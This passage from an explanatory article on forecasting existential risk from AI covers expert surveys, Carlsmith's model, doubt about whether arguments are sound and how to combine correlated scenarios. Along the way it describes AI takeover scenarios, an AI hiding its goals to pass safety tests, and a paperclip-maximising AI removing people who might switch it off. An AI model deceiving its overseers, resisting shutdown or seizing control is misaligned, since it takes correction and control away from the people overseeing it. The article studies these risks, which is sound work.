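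The headline estimate also depends heavily on a few respondents who gave extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. It's hard to know whether these respondents had unusual insight or had misunderstood the question.

A deeper objection is that disagreement between people doesn't measure how much the risk varies between possible worlds. If every respondent thought humanity's survival depended on a coin toss in 2040, they would all answer 50%. They would also all answer 50% if they thought alignment was equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. The survey would show no spread in either case, although in the second every respondent believes that the world is either very safe or very dangerous. A wide spread of answers could also come from people who reason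 differently about the same world. Bates acknowledged relying on the survey to represent the underlying reality. Without that assumption, the 5,000 forecasts describe a mixture of 42 people's opinions and are weak evidence that the actual risk is probably below 3%.

### A model that readers can change

Martin, Chrisman and Englander published an interactive model in 2023 that makes some of these choices visible. It runs in a web browser and starts with six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's premises. A user can enter her own probabilities, or load those of the people who reviewed his argument for Open Philanthropy, and immediately see the resulting risk. She can also replace one reviewer's answer to a single premise with her own and see how much the total changes.

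To represent uncertainty about the inputs, the model fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the odds that the reviewers gave for each premise. When the curves are centred on the reviewers' median answers, the model gives about a 10% chance that an expert's overall probability exceeds 17% and a 5% chance that it exceeds 27%. Martin and colleagues describe this as variation in expert opinion, which is more careful than treating it as a distribution over possible worlds.

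If the user starts from Carlsmith's original probabilities and widens the curves, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean stays almost constant. The mean falls slightly because the model holds the median of each input fixed. In a model where survival needs several things to go right, wider curves raise the median risk instead. If humanity survives only when two safeguards both hold, and each is equally likely to have a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of holding, the median risk is 91% and the mean is 75%. If each safeguard were known to have a 0.5 chance, both figures would be 75%. Uncertainty therefore favours neither optimists nor pessimists, but reporting medians can make it seem to favour optimists when the model lists the conditions for catastrophe, and pessimists when it lists the conditions for survival.

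The model also lets users include broader comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of human extinction, and choose how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's argument. Users can therefore account for a doubt that they cannot enter with the six sliders, namely that the whole argument may be the wrong kind of argument. However, the model treats the doubts about the six inputs as independent, so anyone who thinks those doubts are correlated will get a mean that is too low.

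### When the argument may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doubt about a whole argument. A calculation supplies the probability of a catastrophe on the supposition that the calculation is sound. The overall probability has to include the other possibility:

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a model gives a 0.1% risk from AI. A forecaster is 90% confident that the model is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if she learned that it wasn't. Her estimate should be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%. This is about eleven times the model's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is unsound. Even if the model's figure were zero, her estimate would still be 1%.

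Ord and colleagues developed the formula for any unlikely disaster with very high stakes, then applied it to particle colliders. One safety study had put the risk that a collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The study's argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the risk that the study had calculated. The argument did contain an error, because it counted the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the study's conclusion was true although its argument was unsound.

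An argument can fail in three places, and Ord and colleagues suggest judging them separately:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- The model may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.
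- The calculation may contain a slip. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A forecaster who gives each of the three parts a 97% chance of being right, given that the earlier parts are right, should be about 91% confident in the whole. For AI risk, the calculation is usually a short multiplication that anyone can check, and most of the doubt concerns the first two parts.

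The correction changes extreme estimates most. The strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories* gives each of four ways to survive a 90% chance and gets a risk of 0.01%. If there is a 5% chance that this argument is unsound, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the estimate rises to 0.51%, about fifty times higher. Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. An argument for a 99% risk that is 90% likely to be sound, with a risk of 10% otherwise, supports an estimate of about 90%. A moderate estimate may change little, and could rise or fall. Someone who is 70% confident in Carlsmith's original 5% should estimate 6.5% if she would otherwise give 10%, but 4.1% if she would otherwise give 2%.

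P(X|unsound) is the hardest number to estimate. In the first example, replacing the 10% with 1% gives an overall risk of about 0.2%, and replacing it with 50% gives about 5.1%. If an argument fails, a forecaster has to use whatever she would have believed without it, which may come from a base rate, another argument or a guess. The formula can't resolve disagreements about that estimate. But it does show that a sceptic can't defend 0.1% merely by saying that the model is probably right, because she also needs a reason to think the risk is low if the model is wrong.

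Critics might say that such reasoning could make anything look dangerous, since even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more or less likely to do that than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer is less helpful to someone who thinks AI is safe, because people have described many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

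A second argument can reduce the doubt if it fails independently of the first. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 0.1% if at least one is sound and 10% if neither is. The chance that both are unsound is 1%, so the overall risk falls from 1.1% with one argument to about 0.2% with two. But arguments about AI often share assumptions. For example, two optimistic calculations that assume developers will notice dangerous behaviour in time will both fail if developers don't.

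Forecasters should also avoid correcting twice for faulty arguments. An overall judgement may already allow for them, as the sceptics' median of 0.12% in the 2023 exercise perhaps did. Raising such an estimate automatically would be a mistake, but it is reasonable to ask each sceptic how much of her figure comes from the chance that her main argument is wrong.

### What a range can add

A single probability can leave out information that matters when there is more than one decision to make. In Bates's example, a woman is buying a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of a fire each year. A builder then tells her that the risk is 50% a year if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. If she thinks there is about an 18% chance that Smith did it, her probability of a fire in the first year is still about 10%,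 and the fair price of a year's insurance doesn't change. But she now has a reason to find out who did the wiring.

Her five-year forecast also changes. If every year carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one fire in five years would be 41%. With an 18% chance of Smith's wiring, it is only about 22%, because most of the risk is in houses that would probably burn more than once. A forecaster who extends an uncertain yearly AI risk over a century should likewise calculate the century's risk for each possible yearly rate and then average the results. Averaging the yearly rates first would make the total too high.

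The buyer has a probability for each possible risk. Some philosophers think the evidence is often too thin to justify such probabilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes the proposal to represent a person's belief by the set of all probability functions compatible with her evidence. She might say that the risk is between 1% and 20% and decline to call any figure in that range more likely than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to learn from evidence is to update every member of the set. If new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of catastrophe, her 1% becomes 5.7% and her 20% becomes 60%.

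The two ends of a range don't capture everything a person believes. Someone with a range of 10% to 90% for catastrophe has the same range for survival, but the ends alone don't show that the two probabilities must always add up to 100%. A range can also be too wide for evidence to narrow. If it includes every probability between 0 and 1, evidence changes each one, but the updated probabilities still cover the whole range. This problem is called belief inertia, a term in the title of Vallinder's paper.

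More evidence can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose the forecaster gives a fair coin exactly a 50% chance of landing heads and gives the claim "alignment is easy" a range from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows both facts tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if alignment is easy. Her probability for heads must now equal her probability that alignment is easy, so it widens from 50% to a range from 10% to 90%. Critics often treat this as a reason to reject ranges, but Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories.

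A more practical difficulty with ranges is that they may not determine a choice. Adam Elga gives the example of two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% can find each bet optional and decline both. Elga concludes that rational probabilities must be precise. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the argument does not establish this.

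The same gap appears in policy. Suppose a restriction on AI is worth its costs only if the risk exceeds 5%, and an official's range is 1% to 20%. She can honestly report that range, but to act on it she needs either a rule for choosing or a single probability. She could plan for the worst figure and adopt the restriction. She could also follow a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi that permits any option that comes out best on at least one probability in the set, which would let her adopt the restriction or reject it. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a doctoral thesis, surveys several such rules and concludes that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult. Waiting for better numbers doesn't avoid the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the *Challenger* disaster and points out that doing nothing is one of the options, and that people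 have to choose among them with rough and contested probabilities.

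## Comparing scenarios that are not independent

A forecaster might put a sudden AI takeover at 10% and an AI-driven war that ruins humanity's future at 7%. She can't work out from these two numbers alone the chance that at least one of them happens, or whether a new argument about takeover should change her estimate for war. Both answers depend on how the scenarios are related.

Four scenarios come up repeatedly. In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize control from people. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence little by little as AI does more to run society. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) credits this idea to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who think the danger may come from several social systems that each drift away from human control. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe. In an AI-driven war, people fight a war that advances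 in AI make possible or much worse.

### How two scenarios can relate

| Relation | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One contains the other | Misuse includes the release of a virus designed with AI | The narrower scenario cannot be more probable and adds nothing to the total |
| They exclude each other | By 2100 everyone is dead; in 2100 people are alive but permanently powerless | Their probabilities add up |
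| They share a cause | Rivalry between great powers leads to both careless AI development and war | Evidence for one is usually evidence for the other |
| One changes the chance of the other | Armies at war hand their weapons over to AI, which makes a takeover easier | Preventing the first also reduces the risk of the second |

It's easy to miss when one scenario includes another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists a 10–25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and notes that it includes intentional misuse. Someone who assigns 15% to loss of control alone may therefore consider it more likely than Amodei does, even though 15% falls within his range.

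Whether two scenarios exclude each other often depends on how a forecaster defines them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misuse may involve autonomous systems. If terrorists release an AI system that escapes their control and seizes power, that history is both misuse and takeover. A forecaster who classifies histories by what started them would count this one as misuse. Her estimate for takeover would then be lower than that of someone who classifies histories by how they end, even if the two agreed about everything that could happen.

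A common cause and a direct influence can produce the same correlation but call for different policies. If great-power rivalry causes both war and the careless AI development that could lead to a takeover, a ceasefire that leaves the rivalry in place does little to prevent a takeover. If war makes a takeover easier, the ceasefire also reduces the risk of takeover. An influence can also reduce risk, as when an alarming accident leads to stricter regulation.

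### Slow harms and sudden ones

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of route to an existential catastrophe. A risk is "decisive" if it concerns an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. A risk is "accumulative" if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

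Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind of scenario with a story set in 2035. Fake videos sway elections, criminals break into networked household devices, governments watch everyone, and trading algorithms unsettle the markets. Each problem looks manageable by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and societies that no longer trust their institutions start to collapse.

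Accumulative histories make it hard to divide the risk between causes. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". If every catastrophic future has exactly one such point, a forecaster can sort the futures by what happened there and add up the probabilities. But suppose she gives 6% to a collapse that requires both widespread distrust and a major cyberattack. Preventing either one would remove the whole 6%, so she cannot add the two reductions and claim that preventing both would remove 12%.

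In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) sets out a model in which AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make each other much worse, and together they amount to an existential catastrophe or lead to one. He expects the harms to interact mainly because some reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated attacks could use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in Britain. Rich people might be able to protect themselves and so have little reason to act, while disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong.

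A polycrisis could also make a takeover more likely. If people had already handed most important decisions to AI systems, these systems would need less ability and less appetite for power to take the rest, and a divided society would be slower to stop them. A takeover attempt that would fail today might then succeed. Suppose a forecaster gives a polycrisis a 20% chance, and a takeover a 10% chance if there is one and 2% if there isn't. Her overall probability of takeover is

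0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

If she had pictured the takeover happening in a society like today's, she would have said 2%.

Bales gives no probabilities and claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study. Bales also deliberately sets aside helpful interactions, such as AI making governments more capable. The paper therefore gives forecasters a reason to consider what state society would be in when a takeover attempt came, but it doesn't show how far they should raise their estimates.

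Kasirzadeh treats decisive and accumulative routes as complementary. A takeover during a polycrisis could count as either type, because it is abrupt but succeeds only because of a long decline. Someone who assigns 5% to each type and adds the two counts this scenario twice if both estimates include it.

### Two surveys of scenarios

In August 2020, three researchers asked specialists in AI safety and governance which scenarios they found most likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report that they contacted 135 people and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability of each of five scenarios, with a catch-all for anything else:

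- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world (the "Superintelligence" scenario).
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they eventually kill people or permanently take control from them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
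- People fight a war that would not have ruined the future without advances in AI.
- Someone intentionally misuses AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for the catch-all was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents' median confidence was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

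Adding these medians would be a mistake. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and their medians total at most 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three, the median total was 50%. Many respondents gave a high probability to just one of the three, which raised their own totals without raising the median for any one scenario by much.

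The respondents also answered on the assumption that a catastrophe had already happened. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives their median probability of an AI-related catastrophe as about 10%, so a scenario with a 12.5% share of that risk would have an overall probability of roughly 1.25%. A scenario's share can also rise when no scenario has become more dangerous. If five mutually exclusive scenarios have a 2% chance each, each has a 20% share of the total. If one of them is war, and a treaty makes it impossible without affecting the other four, the share of each remaining scenario rises to 25%.

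A reader tried to compare research fields by linking each scenario in the survey with the field that might prevent it. Clarke replied that the scenarios overlap and that better cooperation would probably make both misaligned AI and war less likely. Clarke and colleagues had tried to keep the scenarios apart, for instance by excluding AI-driven war from misuse, but they acknowledged that some problems remained. They also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, to include any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, so even a nuclear war might count if a well-designed AI would have prevented it.

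These answers are six years old and mainly of historical interest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, using wider categories and a much lower threshold for catastrophe. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030, so most such events would not be existential. The table gives the experts' average estimates for the five risks they considered most severe, assuming no additional precautions.

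| Risk | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

### Limits on a total

It's tempting to add the five figures in the table, which gives 89.9%. The rule for two events shows what is missing:

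P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts twice the histories in which both events occur, so the probability that at least one occurs is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). A forecaster who doesn't know the overlap can still set limits on this probability. It can't be lower than the larger of P(A) and P(B), which it equals when one scenario contains the other. It can't be higher than 100% or the sum of P(A) and P(B), and it equals that sum when the scenarios exclude each other.

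By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one of the five catastrophes lies between about 21.5% and 89.9%. If they were independent, it would be

1 − 0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834 × 0.872 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Even these limits are rough, because each expert rated only risks within their own expertise and the five averages come from partly different people.

The 24 risks are unlikely to be independent. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition seems to be more a common cause of other risks than a separate route to catastrophe, since it does harm by leading developers to release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 chances were independent and each exactly 10%, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but Saeri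 and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They did not ask the experts for the joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. With 18 chances of 10% and no information about how they overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

The probabilities of different severity levels can be added within a single risk. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the study's results, each expert divided 100% among five severity levels. Because these levels exclude each other, the chance that false information causes at least severe harm is the chance of severe harm plus the chance of catastrophic harm.

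The relation between scenarios matters less when the probabilities are small. Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and about 3% for engineered pandemics combine to between 10% and 13%, however much they overlap. In *The Precipice*, he also explains why the larger of two risks can matter more than its size suggests. If humanity faces independent risks of 50% and 10%, the total risk is 55%. Eliminating the larger risk leaves 10%, a reduction of 45 percentage points. Eliminating the smaller one leaves 50%, a reduction of 5 points, because in half of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, the larger risk causes one anyway. Eliminating the larger risk therefore lowers the total risk nine times as much, although that risk is only five times as large.

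### One cause behind two scenarios

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the great powers enter an all-out race to build AI. Call this race H. She gives a sudden takeover, A, a 30% chance with the race and 1% without it. She gives a ruinous AI-driven war, B, a 20% chance with the race and 2% without it. Her overall probabilities are then

P(A) = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.097

P(B) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

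A takeover could happen during a war, so A and B can overlap. The simplest assumption is that they are independent once she knows whether there is a race. The chance of both is then 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 1.8%. The table compares this assumption with others.

| How takeover and war relate | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every such war leads to a takeover | 7.4% | 9.7% |
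| Independent once she knows whether there is a race | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Independent, ignoring the race | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| Exclusive | 0% | 17.1% |

Ignoring the common cause raises the total by only about one percentage point here, but the error grows with the number of scenarios. If ten scenarios each had a 30% chance with the race and 1% without it, treating them as independent would give a total probability of 64%. Accounting for the race gives 36%, because the catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures.

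This concentration also affects what is worth preventing. The chance of at least one of the original two catastrophes is 44% with the race and 3% without it. Preventing the race would therefore cut the overall chance from 15.3% to 3%, while making a takeover impossible would cut it only to 7.4%, and making the war impossible only to 9.7%. Ord calls a condition that increases existential risk in this way a "risk factor", and war between great powers is his main example.

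Independence given H is itself an assumption. If a war would lead armies to give AI systems more control, takeover and war are still correlated after the forecaster knows whether there is a race. The overlap would then be larger than 1.8%, and the total lower than 15.3% for the same P(A) and P(B).

### How far a revision spreads

If new evidence persuades the forecaster to raise her estimate for takeover from about 10% to about 16%, she has to ask which of her assumptions has changed. She might now think that the race is more likely, or that a takeover would be more likely if the race happened.

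| | Original estimates | Chance of the race rises from 30% to 50% | Chance of takeover given the race rises from 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 9.7% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| War | 7.4% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| At least one | 15.3% | 23.5% | 20.1% |

The two revisions change her estimate for takeover by nearly the same amount. But a failed arms-control summit, which makes the race more likely, should also raise her estimate for war by about half. A discovery that AI systems are better at hiding their goals than she had thought should change only her estimate for takeover. Someone who hears only that she now puts takeover at 16% can't tell which revision she made or what she thinks about war.

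Experts seem to make connected revisions of this kind. Saeri and colleagues also asked them to suppose that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition. The expected severity of all 24 risks also fell. The experts therefore see better precautions as a common cause of lower risk, though they may have imagined different precautions.

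When outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, raising the probability of one lowers the total probability of the others. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to takeover being the first existential catastrophe, 3% to misuse being the first, and 92% to neither. If she raises takeover to 15%, the other two must fall from 95% to 85% in total. The usual method is to multiply each by 85/95, which leaves misuse at 2.7% and neither at 82.3%. This update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is right when her evidence concerns only whether takeover comes first and doesn't affect how likely misuse is compared with neither.

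Scaling gives the wrong answer when the evidence also affects the other outcomes. If she raised her probability of takeover because developers had abandoned their safety rules, she should probably raise misuse too. She might end with 15% for takeover, 5% for misuse and 80% for neither. Or she might realise that many of the people she imagined misusing AI would lose control of it before they could do much harm. This changes which disaster comes first in those futures, but does not make disaster more likely. She could raise takeover from 5% to 7% and lower misuse from 3% to 1%, keeping the probability of neither at 92%.

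### Which catastrophe comes first

If a war kills everyone in 2050, AI can't take over in 2070. Statisticians call such events competing risks. Heart disease and cancer are another example, because a patient might die of heart disease before cancer could kill them. The probability of an AI takeover could therefore mean either the chance that it happens before any competing event or the chance that it would happen if no competing event prevented it.

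Suppose takeover has a constant rate of a = 0.2% a year and war a constant rate of b = 0.1% a year, over T = 75 years. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − e^(−(a + b)T), where e is about 2.718. This comes to 20.1%. Takeover accounts for two-thirds of the combined rate, so the chance that it comes first is

[a/(a + b)] × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T)) = 2/3 × 20.1% ≈ 13.4%.

The chance that war comes first is 6.7%. If takeover were the only risk, its probability would be 1 − e^(−aT), or 13.9%. The probability of war would be 7.2% if it were the only risk.

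Only one scenario can come first, so the chances of coming first add up to the correct total of 20.1%. The standalone figures add up to 21.1%, which is slightly too high. If both rates were ten times higher, the standalone figures would be 78% and 53%, which add up to more than 100%, while the chances of coming first would be 60% and 30%.

Competing risks also reduce the benefit of preventing any one of them. Eliminating the risk of war in this example would lower the total from 20.1% to 13.9%, a drop of 6.2 points rather than 6.7, because a takeover would later happen in some of the futures where war was prevented. This calculation assumes that preventing war leaves the yearly rate of takeover unchanged. If war makes takeover easier, preventing war would lower the total by more than 6.2 points.

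Another catastrophe is more likely to preempt a slow scenario than a fast one. Suppose gradual disempowerment would have a 20% chance of becoming permanent around 2100 if nothing else went wrong, but there is a 30% chance that a sudden catastrophe comes earlier. If the two are independent, the probability that gradual disempowerment happens first is 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. A similar effect may explain why 69% of respondents to the 2021 survey had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these researchers may simply have come to think that other catastrophes were more likely to happen first. If so, they could still consider a hostile superintelligence as dangerous as they ever did, provided humanity survives long enough to build one.

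One existential catastrophe can follow another. For example, a permanent dictatorship established in 2050 would not stop AI from killing everyone in 2080. A history with both events counts once towards the probability of existential catastrophe, dated 2050, but it also counts towards the probability of extinction by 2100. An estimate of the probability of extinction that counts only the first catastrophe in each history will therefore be too low.

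### Repairing estimates that contradict each other

People who judge related scenarios separately often give probabilities that cannot all be right. Suppose a forecaster treats four outcomes as mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and gives 10% to takeover, 6% to misuse, 4% to war and 90% to no catastrophe, which add up to 110%. Her first three answers imply a 20% risk of catastrophe, while her fourth implies 10%. Part of the difference may arise because listing specific ways a catastrophe could happen makes one seem more likely.

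Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, repair such estimates by finding the nearest consistent set of probabilities. They measure distance as the sum of the squared changes. In the forecaster's case, the nearest consistent set subtracts 2.5 percentage points from each answer. The table compares this with dividing every answer by 1.1.

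| | Stated | Nearest consistent set | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| Misuse | 6% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| War | 4% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Implied risk | 20% or 10% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A strong argument for squared distance is that the repair improves the forecaster's Brier score, added up over all four outcomes, by 0.0025 whatever happens (lower is better). If no catastrophe occurs, the stated answers score 0.0252 and the repaired ones 0.0227. If takeover occurs, the scores are 1.6252 and 1.6227. On this measure, the forecaster has no reason to keep her original answers.

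For rare events, however, the method can be crude. It subtracts 2.5 points from both war and no catastrophe, which cuts the probability of war by more than half but hardly changes the other. Had she given war only 1%, the method would have reduced it to zero. Scaling keeps the ratios between the outcomes and never reduces a small probability to zero. It gives the closest consistent probabilities if distance is measured by relative entropy, which uses the logarithms of the ratios between old and new probabilities. Both methods remove the contradiction, but subtraction leaves a risk of 12.5% and scaling leaves 18.2%, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either.

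Automatic repairs can also produce views that nobody holds. Suppose someone puts takeover at 10% and an AI catastrophe of any kind at 7%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, and the nearest consistent answer is 8.5% for both. That implies a zero chance of misuse, war or any other AI catastrophe without a takeover, which she almost certainly doesn't believe. She would do better to ask which figure she had thought about more carefully. If it was the 10%, she should keep it and raise the figure for all AI catastrophes above 10%. If it was the 7%, she should lower her figure for takeover enough to leave room for the other scenarios.

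Inconsistency can also be a sign of careless judgement. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports two studies in which people answered extra, logically related questions. The researchers adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. However, the researchers could check the answers to those questions, and someone can be perfectly consistent about AI and still be badly wrong.

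## Weighing an argument for a higher estimate

A forecaster's estimates can be consistent with one another and still be too low. Suppose she publishes a 5% estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and a commenter argues for 35%. She learns some reasons for a higher estimate, and she also learns that the commenter believes the conclusion. She should weigh the reasons first, as if the comment were anonymous. If she raises her estimate because of the reasons, and raises it again because they persuaded the commenter, she counts the same reasons twice.

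### The likelihood ratio of an argument

An argument's likelihood ratio is the probability that the forecaster would encounter an argument this good if its conclusion were true, divided by the probability that she would if it were false. If she starts at 5%, a ratio of 2 raises her estimate to 9.5%, a ratio of 3 raises it to 13.6%, and a ratio of about 10 raises it to 35%. The table also uses the two groups' medians from the 2023 exercise as starting points.

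| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.12% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 13.6% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 34.5% | 71% |

An argument that contains no striking new fact will rarely be ten times as likely to turn up when its conclusion is true as when it is false, because clever people can find decent arguments for many false conclusions.

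Most arguments also bear on only one step towards catastrophe, which limits how much they can raise the total. Even a proof that people will have strong incentives to build dangerous systems, to which Carlsmith originally gave 80%, would raise his total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 for the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build would raise that premise from 40% to 57% and the total to 7.3%, if the other premises stayed the same. Proving both of the premises to which he gave 40% would raise the total to 32%, so anyone arguing for 35% would have to change his mind about at least three premises.

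The forecaster should then ask whether she has already counted the argument. Suppose she reads three essays, each of which would justify a ratio of 2 by itself. If they make independent points, the ratios multiply to 8, and her 5% becomes about 30%. If all three make the point that a deceptive AI system could pass its safety tests, she should count it only once, which raises her estimate to about 9.5%. If she already had that point in mind when she chose 5%, she shouldn't change her estimate at all.

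### Is 5% overconfident?

In 2021, Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online and asked for comments. A reader whom he addresses as Rob, apparently the researcher Rob Bensinger, thought the 5% estimate much too low. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen.
2. That is too much confidence to have without strong evidence of safety.
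3. There is no such evidence, and the world looks like one where the catastrophe happens unless something surprising prevents it.
4. So 5% is too low.

The first premise is arithmetic, but the second fails as a general rule. If nobody could reasonably be 95% confident that a particular disaster won't happen, a forecaster would have to assign more than 5% to each possible first existential catastrophe, including an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic, nuclear war and worldwide tyranny. Only one can come first, yet the probabilities of twenty such outcomes would add up to more than 100%. She could easily get to twenty by splitting AI takeovers by the country where they began. Bensinger saw part of this problem himself. He noted that if an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, a person can sensibly be about 95% confident that the next ball won't be magenta.

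The best reply is that the objection applies to the whole class of catastrophes, not to each one. There is only one such class, so nobody can use the rule twenty times. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of six mutually exclusive catastrophes is 95% confident that any particular one won't happen, but only 70% confident that none of them will. Another reader of the draft made the related point that a narrow definition of risk from misaligned AI moves some dangers into neighbouring categories, so Carlsmith should also estimate all AI risk and existential risk from every source.

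This reply keeps the objection from implying absurd totals, but makes it less relevant to Carlsmith, whose 5% covered only power-seeking by misaligned AI before 2070. The reply also gives no reason to think 5% is too low for the whole class. The objection then depends entirely on the third premise, that present trends lead to catastrophe.

Bensinger added that a 5% estimate is no less extreme than a 95% estimate, and asked what further evidence people would expect to see if catastrophe were likely. One reader replied that a very specific event is less likely to happen than not, because most things as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen. People take this one seriously because of a particular argument, so they should estimate the chance that the argument is right. Another reader would have expected people in a world where AI catastrophe was likely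 to pursue money and power more single-mindedly and to be much worse at cooperating, with more plane crashes and a nuclear war some time after 1945. The absence of these things is some evidence of safety, though human behavior is an indirect guide to how AI systems will behave. If the world would look the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming, its present appearance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the forecaster's probability.

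Carlsmith accepted that 5% might be too low. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. But he did not think it strange in itself to be confident that a particular thing won't destroy humanity. He listed what would raise his estimate, such as losing his reasons to expect useful warnings from early failures, or a consensus on a higher figure among experts as numerous and well equipped as those who study climate change. He also rejected the demand that his method assign a high probability to catastrophe if one really is coming. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, it is reasonable to doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right.

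### Why Carlsmith moved to over 10%

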